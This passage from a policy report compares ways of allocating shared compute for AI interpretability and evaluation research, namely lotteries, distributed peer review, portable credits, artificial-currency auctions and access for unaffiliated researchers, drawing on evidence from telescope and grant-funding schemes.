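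The main objection to a lottery is that it can reject a clearly better proposal in favour of a weaker one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this can happen when every proposal above a threshold has the same chance of being drawn. Funders can avoid the worst cases by accepting the best applications outright and drawing lots only among the next group, as the Volkswagen Foundation did in a scheme for risky research. However, the lottery replaced only the last decision, and most of the work came earlier. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* notes that the foundation's staff still spent a lot of time on the first selection.

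In *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025), the UK government's Metascience Unit reports on simulations and trials of partial randomisation near the budget cut-off, and judges the evidence too weak to call the method a highly effective tool. This judgement seems right for compute too. A lottery could help an evaluation project that reviewers find sound but unexciting, provided it passes the threshold. It would not help a project that is too small to apply or whose author has no employer.

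Gateway's draws would allow a lottery study like one already done for research grants. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, compared winners and losers of a New Zealand lottery for health research grants, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years.

### Distributed peer review

Asking applicants to review one another's proposals began as an idea for sharing telescopes, which, like supercomputers, are expensive, oversubscribed and useful to many groups. The astronomer Michael Merrifield, who wrote *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009) with the mathematician Donald Saari, had 113 applications to assess for the European Southern Observatory (ESO). ESO receives about 900 proposals every six months, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020).

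ESO later tested distributed review with 172 volunteers in a trial that did not affect who got telescope time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that agreement on the top quarter of proposals was about 40% for both distributed review and panels. Chance alone would give 25%, so neither method was very consistent.

The largest body of evidence comes from ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile that switched most of its proposals to distributed review in 2021. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) analysed more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews from before and after the change. Panel members used to read about 100 proposals each, while reviewers now rank ten. Two reviewers agree on which of two proposals is better only 56% to 57% of the time, about the same as panel members before they met. Discussion raised panel members' agreement to between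 63% and 71%.

A panel meeting improves agreement, but reviewers often disagree under either system. This supports drawing lots among proposals with similar scores, since their exact order is already partly luck. Carpenter and Corvillón caution that ALMA began hiding applicants' names at the same time, so the two effects cannot be separated.

Requests for less than 10 hours of telescope time ranked worse under distributed review than under panels, and requests for 40 to 50 hours ranked better. Carpenter and Corvillón think this is probably because the observatory had begun to encourage more ambitious proposals. A compute programme that has the same people review large and small requests should still check whether small ones are at a disadvantage.

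Distributed review of research grants is faster, but it doesn't reduce the total work. The UK Metascience Unit found that a trial cut about three months from the process, making it 53% to 65% faster than typical UKRI calls. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) and the Volkswagen Foundation ran distributed and panel review in parallel on about 140 proposals. According to RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, each person spent about 60% less time reviewing, but each proposal received at least three times as much attention in total. Eight of the ten proposals that applicants chose also reached the panel's final stage, though the panel would not necessarily have funded all eight.

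The UK Metascience Unit found that the consistency of scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, where 1 means perfect agreement. AIRR's open access call asked each applicant to read up to five proposals. If each proposal also got five reviews, the standard formula for averaging independent scores would put consistency at a little over 0.5.

In a survey described in Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age*, 66% of respondents disagreed strongly or very strongly that the process would find appropriate reviewers for their application. At ALMA, reviewers who knew little about a topic wrote comments that their peers rated about as highly as those of experts. This should only mildly reassure an interpretability team, because ALMA's reviewers all work on astronomy and are matched to proposals by software, whereas AIRR's reviewers can come from fields other than the team's.

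Gaming is the usual objection to distributed review, but separate pools with separate budgets prevent much of it. The theft of ideas is harder to stop. RoRI (2025) lists it, along with bias and lack of expertise, among reservations about a Volkswagen Foundation trial. In AI evaluation, a reviewer from an AI company might receive a detailed plan to test that company's model, so applicants should be able to name organisations that must not see their proposal.

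Distributed review suits medium and large awards best. Reviewers in the German lottery scheme spent about 1.9 hours on each proposal, so five reviews would take more than nine hours, which is a lot to ask of an applicant who wants one server for 20 days. The method could indirectly make smaller awards available, because a programme that can find reviewers more easily has less reason to set a high minimum size. UKRI plans to use distributed review for more of its calls that attract many applications.

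### Portable credits and exchange rates

With portable credits, a programme approves a project before the researcher chooses a machine, as ACCESS does in the United States. Under ACCESS policy, a project without a grant can extend its credits a year at a time for up to five years, as long as it stays within its original limit. That flexibility would help a team that wants to test each new model as it appears. The UK's cloud credits were similar vouchers that businesses could spend with commercial providers.

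Credits partly remove the inference barrier, because the holder can choose a cloud service that keeps a model loaded. They also help when a minimum size applies to one particular machine. Whoever hands out the credits still decides who qualifies and for which subjects.

Credits need an exchange rate between different machines. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend basing it on real research software instead of a single artificial test. Particle physicists already do this with a benchmark built from their own experiments' programs, whose results vary by less than 1% when repeated.

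The choice of test programs would matter a lot for AI research, because interpretability depends mostly on memory, while generating answers for an evaluation also depends on speed. Under a portable scheme with Canada's rates, the team behind the mid-size study could use about a third fewer credits by choosing older A100s over H100s, which would leave the H100s for people who need their speed.

The main weakness, as with ACCESS, is that credits do not guarantee access to a GPU. If the exchange rate for the newest machine is too generous, too many users will choose it. Adjusting the rate to demand would help, and would make the scheme somewhat more like a market.

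### Auctions and artificial currency

A market can use real money or an artificial currency that nobody can buy. Researchers have mainly proposed artificial currency for shared scientific equipment, because charging real money would give well-funded companies most of the machine's time. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) explains that without a price, researchers have no reason to answer honestly when a coordinator asks how much they need a telescope or gene sequencer on a given day.

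*Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a scheme for teams that share processors for training AI models. Each team gets a budget in proportion to its share of the machine. In every round, the system finds the price at which total demand matches the number of processors, and each team receives what it is willing to buy at that price. The paper includes a proof that the scheme is efficient and fair under its assumptions.

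Suppose four groups with equal shares use 64 GPUs for 90 days. Each group's share is 16 GPUs, so each starts with 16 × 90 = 1,440 credits. The mid-size interpretability study needs 16 GPUs for 60 days, which costs 960 credits at one credit per GPU per day. The group running it could afford an average price of up to 1.5 credits. An evaluation group with no deadline could wait for quiet days, when the price might be half as high and its credits would buy twice as much GPU time.

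Nobody reviews the subject or size of each job, so both barriers disappear for groups that have a budget. A group can also keep a model loaded for as long as it is willing to pay, unless the machine has a separate time limit. However, the price could jump halfway through a long interpretability study. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* notes that some researchers need to reserve equipment for several rounds in a row, which blocks others from using it during that time.

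Evidence from real machines is limited and comes from inside companies. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) reports that a pilot auction at Google improved the use of its computers and showed which resources were scarce. Google's teams all work for one employer, which can correct an unfair budget, but a national programme would have to justify its initial budgets to universities, charities and companies. Settling disputes over those budgets could easily take as much effort as peer review.

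Zachariadis and colleagues propose value-aware priority, which would measure how quickly a job loses its value and let urgent jobs go first. This would suit an evaluator with a newly released model, but it faces the same problem of honesty, because everyone has a reason to call their own job urgent. Charging credits for urgency is a sensible answer, and the team lists it as a subject for further research. For now they recommend only an 18-month pilot, costing about £230,000, to test value-aware priority with both honest and exaggerated claims before any machine uses it.

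Newcomers would probably do badly in a market for compute at first, because they don't know when prices fall or how many GPUs they need. A programme could give them a small fixed budget at a guaranteed price, which would in effect reserve a share of the compute for them.

### Accounts for people without an institution

None of these designs would admit unaffiliated researchers, because each changes how a programme chooses among eligible applicants but not who is eligible. A programme would have to change its eligibility rule separately. Zachariadis and colleagues discuss early-career researchers and fields new to supercomputing, but none of their eight recommendations covers people with no employer.

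Grant schemes can include independent researchers, who make up more than 40 of the British Academy's award holders. They got in because the scheme accepts independent applicants, and the lottery only chooses among people who are already eligible. A small humanities grant also carries less risk than an account on a national supercomputer, where a user could attack the system, run a prohibited project or pass the login to someone else.

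Institutions reduce this risk by confirming who a user is and answering for what the user does. A programme could confirm identity itself. ACCESS already requires that foreign collaborators not appear on any of several US government lists, and it could apply the same check to an American who works alone. UKRI plans to verify some applicants in person, for example by interview, when an award carries a higher risk. Interviews would be expensive for thousands of applicants but reasonable for a few dozen a year.

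Responsibility for damage is more difficult, because an individual can't cover a university's losses. A charity or university could host the researcher for a fee, as fiscal sponsors do for small nonprofits. For smaller projects, a programme could avoid most of the problem by giving the researcher access to a hosted model instead of a login to the supercomputer. Someone who can only send questions to a model, or run approved operations on its activations, has far fewer ways to damage the supercomputer.
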